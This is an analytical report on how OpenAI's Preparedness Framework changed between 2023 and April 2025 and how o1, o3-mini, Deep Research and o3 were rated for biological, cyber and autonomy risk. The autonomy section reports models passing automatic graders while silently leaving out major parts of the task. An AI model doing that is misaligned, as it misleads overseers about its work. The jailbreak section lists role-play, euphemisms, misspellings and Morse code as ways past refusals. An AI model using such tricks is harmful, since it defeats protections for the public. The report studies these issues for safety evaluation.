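# From OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework to the April 2025 version: the ratings of o1, Deep Research and o3

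## The Preparedness Framework and the OpenAI releases from o1 to o3

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its Preparedness Framework to test whether a new AI model could help cause catastrophic harm and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI adopted a beta on 18 December 2023 (the 2023 version) and replaced it with Version 2 on 15 April 2025 (the April 2025 version). A day later it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had judged under the new rules. It had judged earlier models of the same family under the 2023 version. Comparing the two groups of ratings therefore requires working out how much of any difference comes from the models and how much from the change in rules.

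OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms, such as hateful content or leaks of personal data, through other policies. The framework began as a company policy, not a law. OpenAI (2023) presented it as another way to meet the voluntary safety commitments it had made that July. The company can change the framework through the same internal process it uses for decisions about models.

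Outsiders learn how OpenAI applies the framework mainly from system cards, the reports it publishes on the safety testing of its models. A typical card covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass those refusals), factual errors and bias, followed by the Preparedness tests. OpenAI writes the cards itself. Even when an outside group has tested the model, the card may give OpenAI's summary of the findings, with a link to the group's own report.

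### The 2023 version

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or carry out AI research. Each area had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. For CBRN, a Low model was about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave real help to people who were already experts, and a High model could enable someone with basic training in a relevant field to make a known weapon. Critical included models that could enable anyone to do so. OpenAI called its levels and thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

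OpenAI recorded the results in a Scorecard, which had to show two ratings for each area. The pre-mitigation rating was for the model without safety training or other protections, and determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard it against theft. The post-mitigation rating was for the model with its protections on. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below in every area, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below in every area.

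In practice, OpenAI's advisory group gave the protected versions of o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini the same levels as the unprotected versions, "to err on the side of caution". The public web page of the *Deep research system card* shows only one level per area.

### Who decides

Under the 2023 version, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. Its findings went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body with members from across the company, which weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, made the decision. The board of directors could review and reverse it.

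The April 2025 version keeps this order, with the board's Safety and Security Committee handling day-to-day oversight. It also keeps the limits on the SAG. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decision on what the group recommends. Both versions let the leadership decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster".

The cards are slightly imprecise about this division of labour. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the o1 card that the SAG "classified" the model as Medium overall. Eight weeks later, OpenAI (2025) wrote in the o3-mini card that the SAG "recommended classifying" that model as Medium, though the rules had not changed. Under the April 2025 version, which is clearer, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the leadership decides on release and accepts any remaining risk.

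### How a test for dangerous capabilities works

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist release a pathogen, so OpenAI tests parts of the task. For biology, it divides the work into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and asks the model detailed questions about each. It wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents. For hacking, it uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. The model gets a computer with common hacking tools and a program that passes its commands to the computer.

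A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. OpenAI reports its CTF results as "pass@12", roughly the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in twelve attempts. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − (1 − *p*)^12. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would therefore pass about 72% of the time. This is a reasonable way to score attacks that a hacker can easily repeat, but it is less informative about attacks where the first failure alerts the defenders.

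The tester also has to bring out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. Testers can use better prompts, extra training or scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools or lets it choose between several next steps. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risk, showed how much scaffolding can matter when it tested o1 on long computer tasks. OpenAI reports that with a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, and o1 did better than the best public model had done on the simple scaffold. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had misused its tools.

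Refusals also make capability hard to measure. A model with safety training declines to answer many of the biology questions, and each refusal scores zero whatever the model knows. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the released model scores 0% on all the practical stages of making a biological weapon, while a research variant without the added safety training, and without web access, scores above 20% on every stage. OpenAI therefore measures capability on variants of this kind. It calls them "pre-mitigation" models in its cards under the 2023 version. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) uses "helpful-only" for an internal model trained to respond even to unsafe prompts. It had already described the pre-mitigation model in much the same way in the o3-mini card, so the method probably changed less than the new name suggests.

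OpenAI sets indicator thresholds, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. When a model meets or approaches a threshold, the SAG examines the data more closely before deciding on a rating, so the score alone does not determine it.

OpenAI calls all these results a lower bound, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a different prompt, a different scaffold or more time. Users may find better methods after release, and OpenAI notes in several cards that people who work with a model for weeks may get effects that a short test misses. Its results for o1-preview support this. In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that the model solved none of the university-level CTF challenges and, in its best result, 7.3% of the professional ones. Three months later, OpenAI reported 25% and 16%, respectively, for the same model in the o1 card. It attributed the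 difference to an updated evaluation method and described the results as differing "slightly", which seems an understatement for a rise from 0% to 25%.

Scores can also be too high. A model that can browse the web may find a published solution instead of working one out, a problem known as contamination. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which Deep Research had found hints or answers online, the model's single-attempt success rate on professional CTF challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. Scores are therefore most reliable as lower bounds when the model cannot browse or the questions have never been online. The error bars in the 2025 cards reflect only the random variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow when a test has few problems.

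### The releases, December 2023 to April 2025

The models in question are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before they answer.

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI adopts the 2023 version.
- 12 September 2024: it publishes the system card for o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a faster model that is good at coding.
- 5 December 2024: the full o1 becomes generally available, with a card of its own.
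- 20 December 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces a preview of o3, according to TechTarget.
- 31 January 2025: OpenAI publishes the card for o3-mini.
- 2 February 2025: it launches Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. The date comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT can now perform comprehensive research for its users* (2025).
- 25 February 2025: the Deep Research card appears, 23 days after the launch. On the same day, an update to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) opens the feature to all subscribers on the Plus plan.
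- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes the April 2025 version.
- 16 April 2025: it releases o3 and o4-mini, along with an open-source coding agent, as Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, reported.

Of these releases, Deep Research is the most useful to compare with o3, because it ran on an early version of that model. OpenAI published the two sets of test results 50 days apart, the first under the 2023 framework and the second under the April 2025 version. Many of the tests were the same, which makes this close to a controlled comparison. Both system cards use 350 virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols, and a set of more than a hundred capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with the same scoring.

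The comparison between Deep Research and o3 is imperfect because OpenAI had optimised Deep Research for web browsing and trained it on data made for that purpose, while the o3 it released in April was a later model with a wider range of tools. The comparison with o1 is even less exact, since o1 was an earlier model and its CTF scores came from a slightly older set of challenges.

OpenAI has continued to use the framework. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first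 model the company had rated Critical, a rating given for cybersecurity risk.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI lists most of the changes in a log at the end of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, adds that the Scorecard is now called the Capabilities Report.

| Subject | 2023 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
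| Tracked areas | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Test for tracking an area | No fixed criteria | Five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, instantaneous or irremediable |
| Persuasion | Tracked area | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Part of CBRN | Research Category |
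| Model autonomy | One tracked area | One Tracked Category (AI self-improvement) and two Research Categories |
| Research Categories | None | Five |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation rating of Medium or below | At High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Post-mitigation rating of High or below | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development |
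| Evidence that protections work | The same capability tests, run again on the protected model | A Safeguards Report on each protection and its effectiveness |
| Form of testing | One general class of evaluations | Automated "scalable evaluations", with expert "deep dives" where needed |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of Scorecard evaluations | Third-party testing where OpenAI judges it warranted and feasible |
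| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Lower priority |
| Riskier releases by rival developers | No specific rule | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions |

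## How o1 and Deep Research were rated under the 2023 version

In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN and persuasion, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Eighty-two days later, it rated Deep Research Medium in all four areas. But both models were rated Medium overall because of how OpenAI combined the four ratings.

### From test scores to a rating

The Preparedness team ran its tests throughout a model's training and again just before launch. It used some of them as indicators, and the SAG reviewed those scores before choosing one risk level for each area. Other tests only provided background. In the o1 card, for example, OpenAI noted that it did not use the high-school hacking challenges in any risk evaluation.

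OpenAI published the scores but not most of the thresholds. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported that the pre-mitigation model achieved "either 2x GPT-4o pass rate or >20% pass rate" on four of the five stages of making a biological weapon. (GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.) This is worded more like a threshold than a result, so it may well be the indicator for Medium. For most other tests, a reader can see that a model scored 47%, but not whether the threshold was 25% or 45%.

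This secrecy gives some weight to a complaint in *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), a paper on AI and hacking. The paper argues that business interests could influence the ratings because OpenAI both defines the framework and polices itself under it. It also objects that the framework lacks outside input. That seems too strong for the tests, since outside biosecurity specialists wrote questions and graded conversations with the models. It is a fairer criticism of the last step, in which an internal group chose the level.

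### The overall level

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a model's overall rating is the highest of its ratings in the four areas. Similarly, the commitments in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) apply as soon as any one area reaches the relevant level. OpenAI's reason was that capabilities do not all improve at the same pace. Averaging the levels could have made a model that was Critical for biological weapons and Low for everything else look moderately safe.

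| Area | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

The rule fits all four models. The number of areas rated Medium rose by one with each model, from one to four, but the overall rating stayed the same, so it showed no difference between GPT-4o and Deep Research.

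The rating for a single area can also leave out how close a model was to the level above or below. OpenAI described GPT-4o as "borderline medium" for persuasion, just above Low. It rated Deep Research Medium for CBRN but thought it was close to High.

### Biology and chemistry

Under the 2023 version, a model was rated Medium for CBRN if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat. OpenAI's examples of such help were details about specific suppliers, plans for distribution, and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists learn in the laboratory and seldom write down). OpenAI based the CBRN ratings on biology and chemistry because it judged from unclassified information that none of the three newer models could meaningfully help with radiological or nuclear weapons.

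OpenAI found that o1, o3-mini and Deep Research could each help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. It used almost the same words for all three models, but the evidence for the finding differed from model to model.

For o1, OpenAI had some direct evidence about experts. Six biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats with the model's help. OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly useful beyond what they could get from the internet, and two thought it had helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. This evidence is weak because six people were describing their own experience and OpenAI reported no comparison group. In a larger exercise, 46 biology experts compared the models' answers with answers that human experts had written using the internet. OpenAI drew each human answer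 at random from the three highest-scoring responses those writers had given in its earlier tests of GPT-4o. The evaluators preferred the pre-mitigation o1 for accuracy 75% of the time and for ease of execution in a laboratory 80% of the time. These results show that o1 could write good answers, but not that an expert with o1 would get further than an expert without it.

OpenAI had tried to measure that difference for GPT-4o. It randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. For Deep Research, it relied mainly on sets of questions, along with the opinions of experts who had tried the model.

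One of these sets tests tacit knowledge. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI reported that Deep Research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it. Both scores were higher than the 63% scored by a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but lower than the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers.

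I would not put much weight on that test as an explanation for the Medium rating, however.

GPT-4o had scored 69% on the same kind of test, based on its consensus answer over ten attempts, and was still rated Low. That score may not be directly comparable with o1's, since o1 clearly beat GPT-4o when OpenAI tested them side by side.

The long-form questions about the five stages of making a weapon probably mattered more. Pre-mitigation o1 often did significantly better than GPT-4o on the four practical stages, but did poorly on ideation. Pre-mitigation Deep Research scored above 20% on all five. OpenAI wrote that the test was "reaching a point of saturation", which is a strange description of scores above 20% unless 20% was the level that mattered. The grading also had a weakness, because OpenAI used o1-preview, one of its own models, to mark the answers and checked the model's marks against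 those of one trusted biosecurity expert.

The results of the laboratory troubleshooting tests were less alarming. On the 108 questions about faulty protocols, Deep Research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, compared with 42% for the median expert. On the 350 virology questions, the released model scored 55% and the pre-mitigation version scored 62%, while OpenAI had reported 59% for o1. All three scores were above the human average.

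So the CBRN rating stayed at Medium, and the scores rose unevenly. OpenAI's description of the risk to the public changed much more:

- In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".
- In January 2025, OpenAI repeated the sentence for o3-mini, but the models now could not "yet" replace those skills.
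- In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI did not specify which tests it meant. The tests with published human baselines mostly compared the models with scientists, so they are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do. The experts who had tried Deep Research thought it would not fully enable the average novice.

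A model could also be rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested this by asking the pre-mitigation models to help design novel weapons. They rated 22 of o1's 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. Deep Research was noticeably better at generating ideas and could connect separate pieces of biological knowledge in new ways, but none of its 31 scenarios reached High. It could not produce an answer that the specialists considered both novel and technically feasible.

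### Model autonomy

A model could reach Medium for autonomy in two ways. It could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server, or it could, with basic scaffolding, "execute well-specified coding tasks on a standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository" (a repository is a project's collection of code).

None of the evidence suggests that the models met the first condition. OpenAI asked o1 and o3-mini to do tasks such as setting up a server running a particular AI model. They sometimes passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the passing attempts found that the models had silently left out major parts of the task. In several cases, o1 or o3-mini had set up an easier AI model than the one specified. OpenAI reported that Deep Research did significantly better than both on subtasks, which are simplified pieces of these tasks.

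The models reached Medium because of their coding performance. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model gets a real project's code and a description of a problem and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

| Model | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Agentless | 40.9% | Low |
| o3-mini, launch candidate | Agentless | 39% | Medium |
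| o3-mini, earlier checkpoint | Internal tools | 61% | Medium |
| Deep Research | Internal tools | 68% | Medium |

o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, and OpenAI attributed the rating to this test. But on the scaffold that both models used, Agentless, o3-mini scored slightly lower than o1. It pulled ahead only with OpenAI's internal tools, which let a model edit files and debug its work over several rounds.

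Part of this difference is real, because o1 could not run code or edit files, and a model that can is more autonomous. But OpenAI had also written that better scaffolding or further training would likely improve o1's score. METR's tests of an earlier version of o1 support this. With adapted scaffolding, it performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. The step from Low to Medium therefore reflects both a better model and a better test, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

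The definition does not settle how o1 should have been rated either. Fixing 41% of problems in real projects sounds harder than completing well-specified tasks in a toy project, but the definition included no success rate. The rating must therefore have depended mostly on the indicator threshold.

The size of Deep Research's improvement over o1 also depends on which card o1's score is taken from. OpenAI listed o1 at 40.9% in o1's own card but at 48% in the o3-mini card. It apparently used the higher figure again when it reported that Deep Research had improved on o1 by 20 points. With the lower figure, the improvement was 27 points.

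To be rated High, a model had to carry out "open-ended, novel ML [machine learning] tasks on a production ML codebase" that would be a significant step towards AI improving itself. OpenAI decided that Deep Research fell short because it still did poorly on tests of realistic research. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, it won at least a bronze medal in only 11%.

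Another test, which asked OpenAI's models to reproduce changes that its employees had made to its internal code, gave a more worrying result. Deep Research scored highest, 30 points above o1. The task resembles OpenAI's 2023 example of High, which was also a change to its own code. But the test included a written description of each change, so the tasks were not very open-ended, which may be why the result did not lead to a High rating.

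o3-mini had scored 0% on the same test only 25 days earlier. OpenAI suspected that the model had failed because it followed instructions poorly and kept trying to use a tool that did not exist. If so, its score was evidence about formatting more than about research ability, and it gave little reassurance that o3-mini was far from High.

### Cybersecurity

A model counted as Medium risk for cybersecurity if it "increases the productivity of operators by an efficiency threshold" on important hacking tasks. OpenAI gave the example of saving more than half of an operator's time. The tasks included turning a known weakness into a working attack, moving through a network towards a goal, and avoiding detection.

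The tests did not measure any of this directly. OpenAI's evidence came from CTF challenges that the model attempted alone, with no human operator whose time it could save. The sample Scorecard in the 2023 version described a hypothetical test closer to the definition, in which people would compete in a hacking competition with and without ChatGPT. The cards for o1, o3-mini and Deep Research contain only the solo results.

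| CTF level | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep Research, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school | 19% | 46% | 61% | 82% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 13% | 21% | 55% |
| Professional | 1% | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| **Rating** | **Low** | **Low** | **Low** | **Medium** |

GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and the other models had twelve. OpenAI also repaired fewer than 10% of the challenges after it tested o1. Neither difference could plausibly explain a rise from 13% to 55%.

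o3-mini, which scored 21% on both harder levels, and o1-preview, which scored 25% and 16%, were below the Medium threshold. Deep Research was above it, with 55% and 47%. Unless OpenAI moved the threshold between these ratings, it was somewhere in the wide gap between those scores.

OpenAI described Deep Research's collegiate score as nearly three times o1's, but it is more than four times the 13% reported in the o1 card. As with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI seems to have used a higher figure for o1 in later comparisons than in that card.

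The 13% score may understate the released o1's ability. o1 scored lower than o1-preview, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI ran the Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1, and says the improvements it made before release included better instruction-following. It considered these changes small enough for the earlier results to remain valid, but the released o1 could still have solved more challenges than the tested version. It would probably still have been rated Low, since o1-preview was rated Low with higher scores.

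Although Deep Research was rated Medium, OpenAI did not believe that releasing it posed a significant risk to the general public, given the differences between CTF challenges and real attacks. In a CTF challenge, the solver knows that a weakness exists, gets a hint about how to start, and faces no defender. A real attacker may have to chain several weaknesses together, avoid detection, and work out which of many flaws are worth pursuing.

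The same differences make the tests a poor way to judge whether a model has reached High. With browsing, Deep Research solved 91% of the collegiate challenges and 70% of the professional ones, but OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold. Under the 2023 version, a High model could find and exploit valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. Short puzzles cannot show much about either ability. OpenAI planned to build a cyber range, a realistic simulated network where it could test complete attacks.

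### Browsing and published solutions

Browsing raised Deep Research's scores on hacking challenges, but much of the gain came from contamination. Its score rose from 55% to 91% on collegiate challenges and from 47% to 70% on professional ones. The challenges came from public competitions, and OpenAI identified many attempts in which the model had found crucial steps, or the hidden string itself, in someone's write-up of the same challenge.

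After OpenAI removed these attempts, some challenges no longer had twelve usable ones, so it compared success rates for a single attempt instead.

| CTF level | With browsing, all attempts | With browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The remaining success rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the higher scores came mainly from contamination and that browsing might not make the model meaningfully better at hacking.

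The usual scoring method makes this problem worse because it gives a model twelve attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a one-in-ten chance of finding a published solution on each attempt would pass most of the challenges, even if it could not solve any of them by itself.

The corrected scores are not exact either. Contamination is easy to detect when a model copies the answer from a web page, but harder when it may have come across part of a solution, or the challenge's source code, without looking for it. If OpenAI missed cases like these, the corrected scores are too high. But the scores could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the removed attempts without the hint. Turning browsing off avoids both problems, though it would not help if the model had already seen a solution in its training data.

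Contamination from browsing did not affect Deep Research's rating. The model met the Medium threshold without browsing, and it stayed below High even when OpenAI counted the contaminated attempts. The correction matters more for comparing models, because the browsing scores would make the improvement from o1 to Deep Research look far larger than it was.

Contamination was also mostly a problem with the hacking tests. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified are public too, but Deep Research scored 68% with or without browsing. Browsing did help on the virology questions, and OpenAI treated the gain as genuine because nobody had published the questions or their answers. The model had found useful background information, which someone planning an attack would also want from it.

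That reasoning partly applies to hacking. OpenAI discounted published solutions because they would not exist for a new target. But many targets are not new, and the 2023 definition of Medium included turning a known exploit into an attack. A model that can find a published method and apply it correctly is useful to someone attacking an old, unpatched system, even if the model could not have worked out the method alone.

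## The removal of the Low and Medium levels and the new rule for release

Every model from GPT-4o to Deep Research had an overall rating of Medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model under the 2023 version. In April 2025, the company removed the Low and Medium levels and rewrote the condition that a more dangerous model has to meet before release.

### The old rule and the new one

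Both versions let OpenAI release a model whose underlying abilities reach High. They differ in what the company has to establish first.

In the 2023 version, OpenAI tied release to the post-mitigation rating. If a model reached High in any area without its protections, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to hold the release until the protections brought the rating back to Medium. Those protections could include limiting access to trusted users. Similarly, OpenAI had to bring a Critical model down to High before making it more capable, although safety work could continue.

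OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical model rated High for persuasion. The Preparedness team proposes protections, the SAG and the leadership agree to them, and the team keeps testing the model with and without them. The model is still rated High without the protections, but Medium with them. An outside auditor confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and the company releases the model.

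OpenAI (2025) restated the limit in a February update on its voluntary commitments, written for the Paris AI summit. It replaced the limit 67 days later.

Under the April 2025 version, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. This promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a model called Astra. The framework requires no safeguards for models below High.

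The old rule tied release to a rating of Medium, which the 2023 version defined for each area. Under the new rule, release depends on whether the protections are adequate, but the April 2025 version does not define "sufficiently", the word it uses for this standard.

The requirements for a High model also depend on the area. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's guidelines call for security against theft and safeguards against misuse by customers. For AI self-improvement, they call only for the security. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that OpenAI would apparently be willing to give the public access to a model rated High for self-improvement, as long as nobody could steal it. The new rule is less strict in this area than the 2023 version, under which a High rating for model autonomy would have blocked release until OpenAI brought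 the rating back to Medium. The change has some logic, since the danger here is that AI research speeds up inside the company, and refusing customers' requests would do little about that.

### Whether Medium had any effect

OpenAI said in the change log of the April 2025 version that it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It added in the announcement that each of the two remaining levels corresponds to specific commitments.

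This is accurate as a description of past release decisions. Models rated Low or Medium faced no restrictions. Mowshowitz regretted the change but set out the argument for it fairly: any model OpenAI might build would be at least Low, everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, and by 2025 any decent model was going to be Medium.

It is less convincing as a reason for removing the level, because the rule also required OpenAI to bring a High model down to Medium or lower. OpenAI had never had to apply that part of the rule, since it had never rated a model High. But in February 2025 it expected its models to cross the High threshold for biology in the near future, and in April it removed the target that those models would have had to meet.

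The Medium ratings also seem to have influenced OpenAI's work on protections, although no rule required that work and the company might have done the same without the label. In the Deep Research card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safety measures because of the growing abilities of its reasoning models and "the Medium post-mitigation risk designations across all four risk areas". The measures included filtering harmful material out of the training data, monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks, tracking and disrupting hacking groups, and teaching the models to refuse certain political persuasion tasks. In a passage on the implications of the Medium rating for cybersecurity, OpenAI added that the model's hacking results made further evaluation, monitoring and mitigation necessary.

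The change also made it harder for outsiders to see differences in risk between models. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted gradations of risk so that it could "get in front of escalating threats". The four levels showed readers that Deep Research was the first model to reach Medium for cybersecurity, whereas with only High and Critical, both it and o1 would have been below High. Mowshowitz had used the old levels as a numerical scale, from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, and had put GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity. OpenAI still publishes test scores, but readers now have to work out for themselves what a rise from 13% to 55% means.

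The April 2025 version replaces the early warning with a commitment by OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if the SAG has not yet made a formal finding. This is probably more useful to OpenAI's engineers than a Medium rating was, but it is less useful to outsiders because the company does not have to announce that it has started.

A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reintroduced a label for models below High. It divides CBRN risk into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Tier 1 combines models that are little better than a search engine (roughly the old Low) with models that give minor help or lower the barriers for experts (roughly the old Medium).

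### A High model that scores 0%

Suppose the helpful-only version of a new model does well enough on OpenAI's biology tests for the SAG to place it at High. OpenAI then trains the version it plans to sell to refuse dangerous requests. When testers ask that version the same questions, it refuses them all and scores 0%. Something similar had already happened with Deep Research, which was rated at a lower level. Its released version scored 0% on the practical stages of making a biological weapon.

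Under the 2023 version, OpenAI had to use the same tests for the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings. The 0% result would have been evidence that the protected model was no more useful to a weapon-maker than a textbook. If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had accepted that evidence, the post-mitigation rating would have fallen to Medium or Low and OpenAI could have released the model.

The 0% result only shows how the model responds to direct questions. The knowledge is still in the model, and a user who gets around the refusals can access all of it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, called the old method "totally inadequate", arguing that safeguards usually work against direct questions but are not robust against jailbreaks.

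The Deep Research card contains evidence for his point. OpenAI reported that outside testers had got past some of the model's refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. The model refused every practical question about biological weapons, but on StrongReject, an academic test that applies common jailbreaks to a broader mix of harmful requests, it avoided unsafe content 93% of the time, compared with 99% for o1.

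An attacker can also repeat a disguised request. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would work about 63% of the time. Testing each question once, without disguise, cannot detect a weakness of that size.

Under the 2023 version, testers also had to look for the "worst known case" with the protected model, and a careful tester would have taken that to mean trying to get past its refusals. Even then, a capability test is a poor way to judge protections, because it covers only the model. Some of the most important protections are outside the model, such as software that reads conversations and blocks dangerous answers, or staff who ban suspicious accounts, and these would not affect the score.

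OpenAI does not seem to have trusted the method much either. As a precaution, the SAG had given o1 and o3-mini no credit for their protections, and Deep Research kept its Medium rating for CBRN despite the 0%. This caution did not affect whether a Medium model could be released, but it would have prevented the release of a High model however good its protections were, because the post-mitigation rating could never have come down. The 2023 rule was therefore either too easy or impossible to satisfy, depending on whether the SAG believed the second round of tests.

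That is a good reason to replace the old rule. In the April 2025 change log, OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" and noted that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. Under the new rule, the model in the example stays at High regardless of how its released version scores. OpenAI can release it only after separately arguing that the protections will hold.

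### What a Safeguards Report contains

OpenAI makes that argument in the Safeguards Report, an internal document. It first identifies the ways somebody could cause severe harm with the model, given how it plans to release the model. For each one, OpenAI chooses safeguards, decides how to measure whether they work, and sets how effective they must be. The finished report lists the routes to harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any important limitations in the evidence.

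Against malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. OpenAI might support this by measuring how much effort expert attackers need to break it.
- If the model does help, monitoring will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Possible evidence includes the share of harmful conversations that the monitors detect, and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak.
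- The people with access will not misuse the model. OpenAI might check customers' identities, or open the model to a small group first and watch for abuse.

For the model in the example, a 0% score would at most be a small part of the evidence for the first claim.

The SAG reads the Safeguards Report alongside the Capabilities Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The 2023 version had nearly the same phrase, followed by a sentence acknowledging that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort. The 2025 version drops that sentence but still provides for a halt at Critical. The leadership still makes the final decision.

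The framework applies to a release only if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already cover. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing. The first report for each kind of risk is especially important because OpenAI may rely on it for later models.

### If a rival takes more risks

A new clause on "marginal risk" covers what happens if another company is less careful. It applies when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a model would raise the level of danger in the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, the company may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area,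 provided that it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show that they are.

OpenAI's announcement described the trigger as a rival that "releases" such a system. The framework's wording is "develop or release", so an unreleased model might also be enough, though it would be harder to argue that one had made OpenAI's safeguards pointless.

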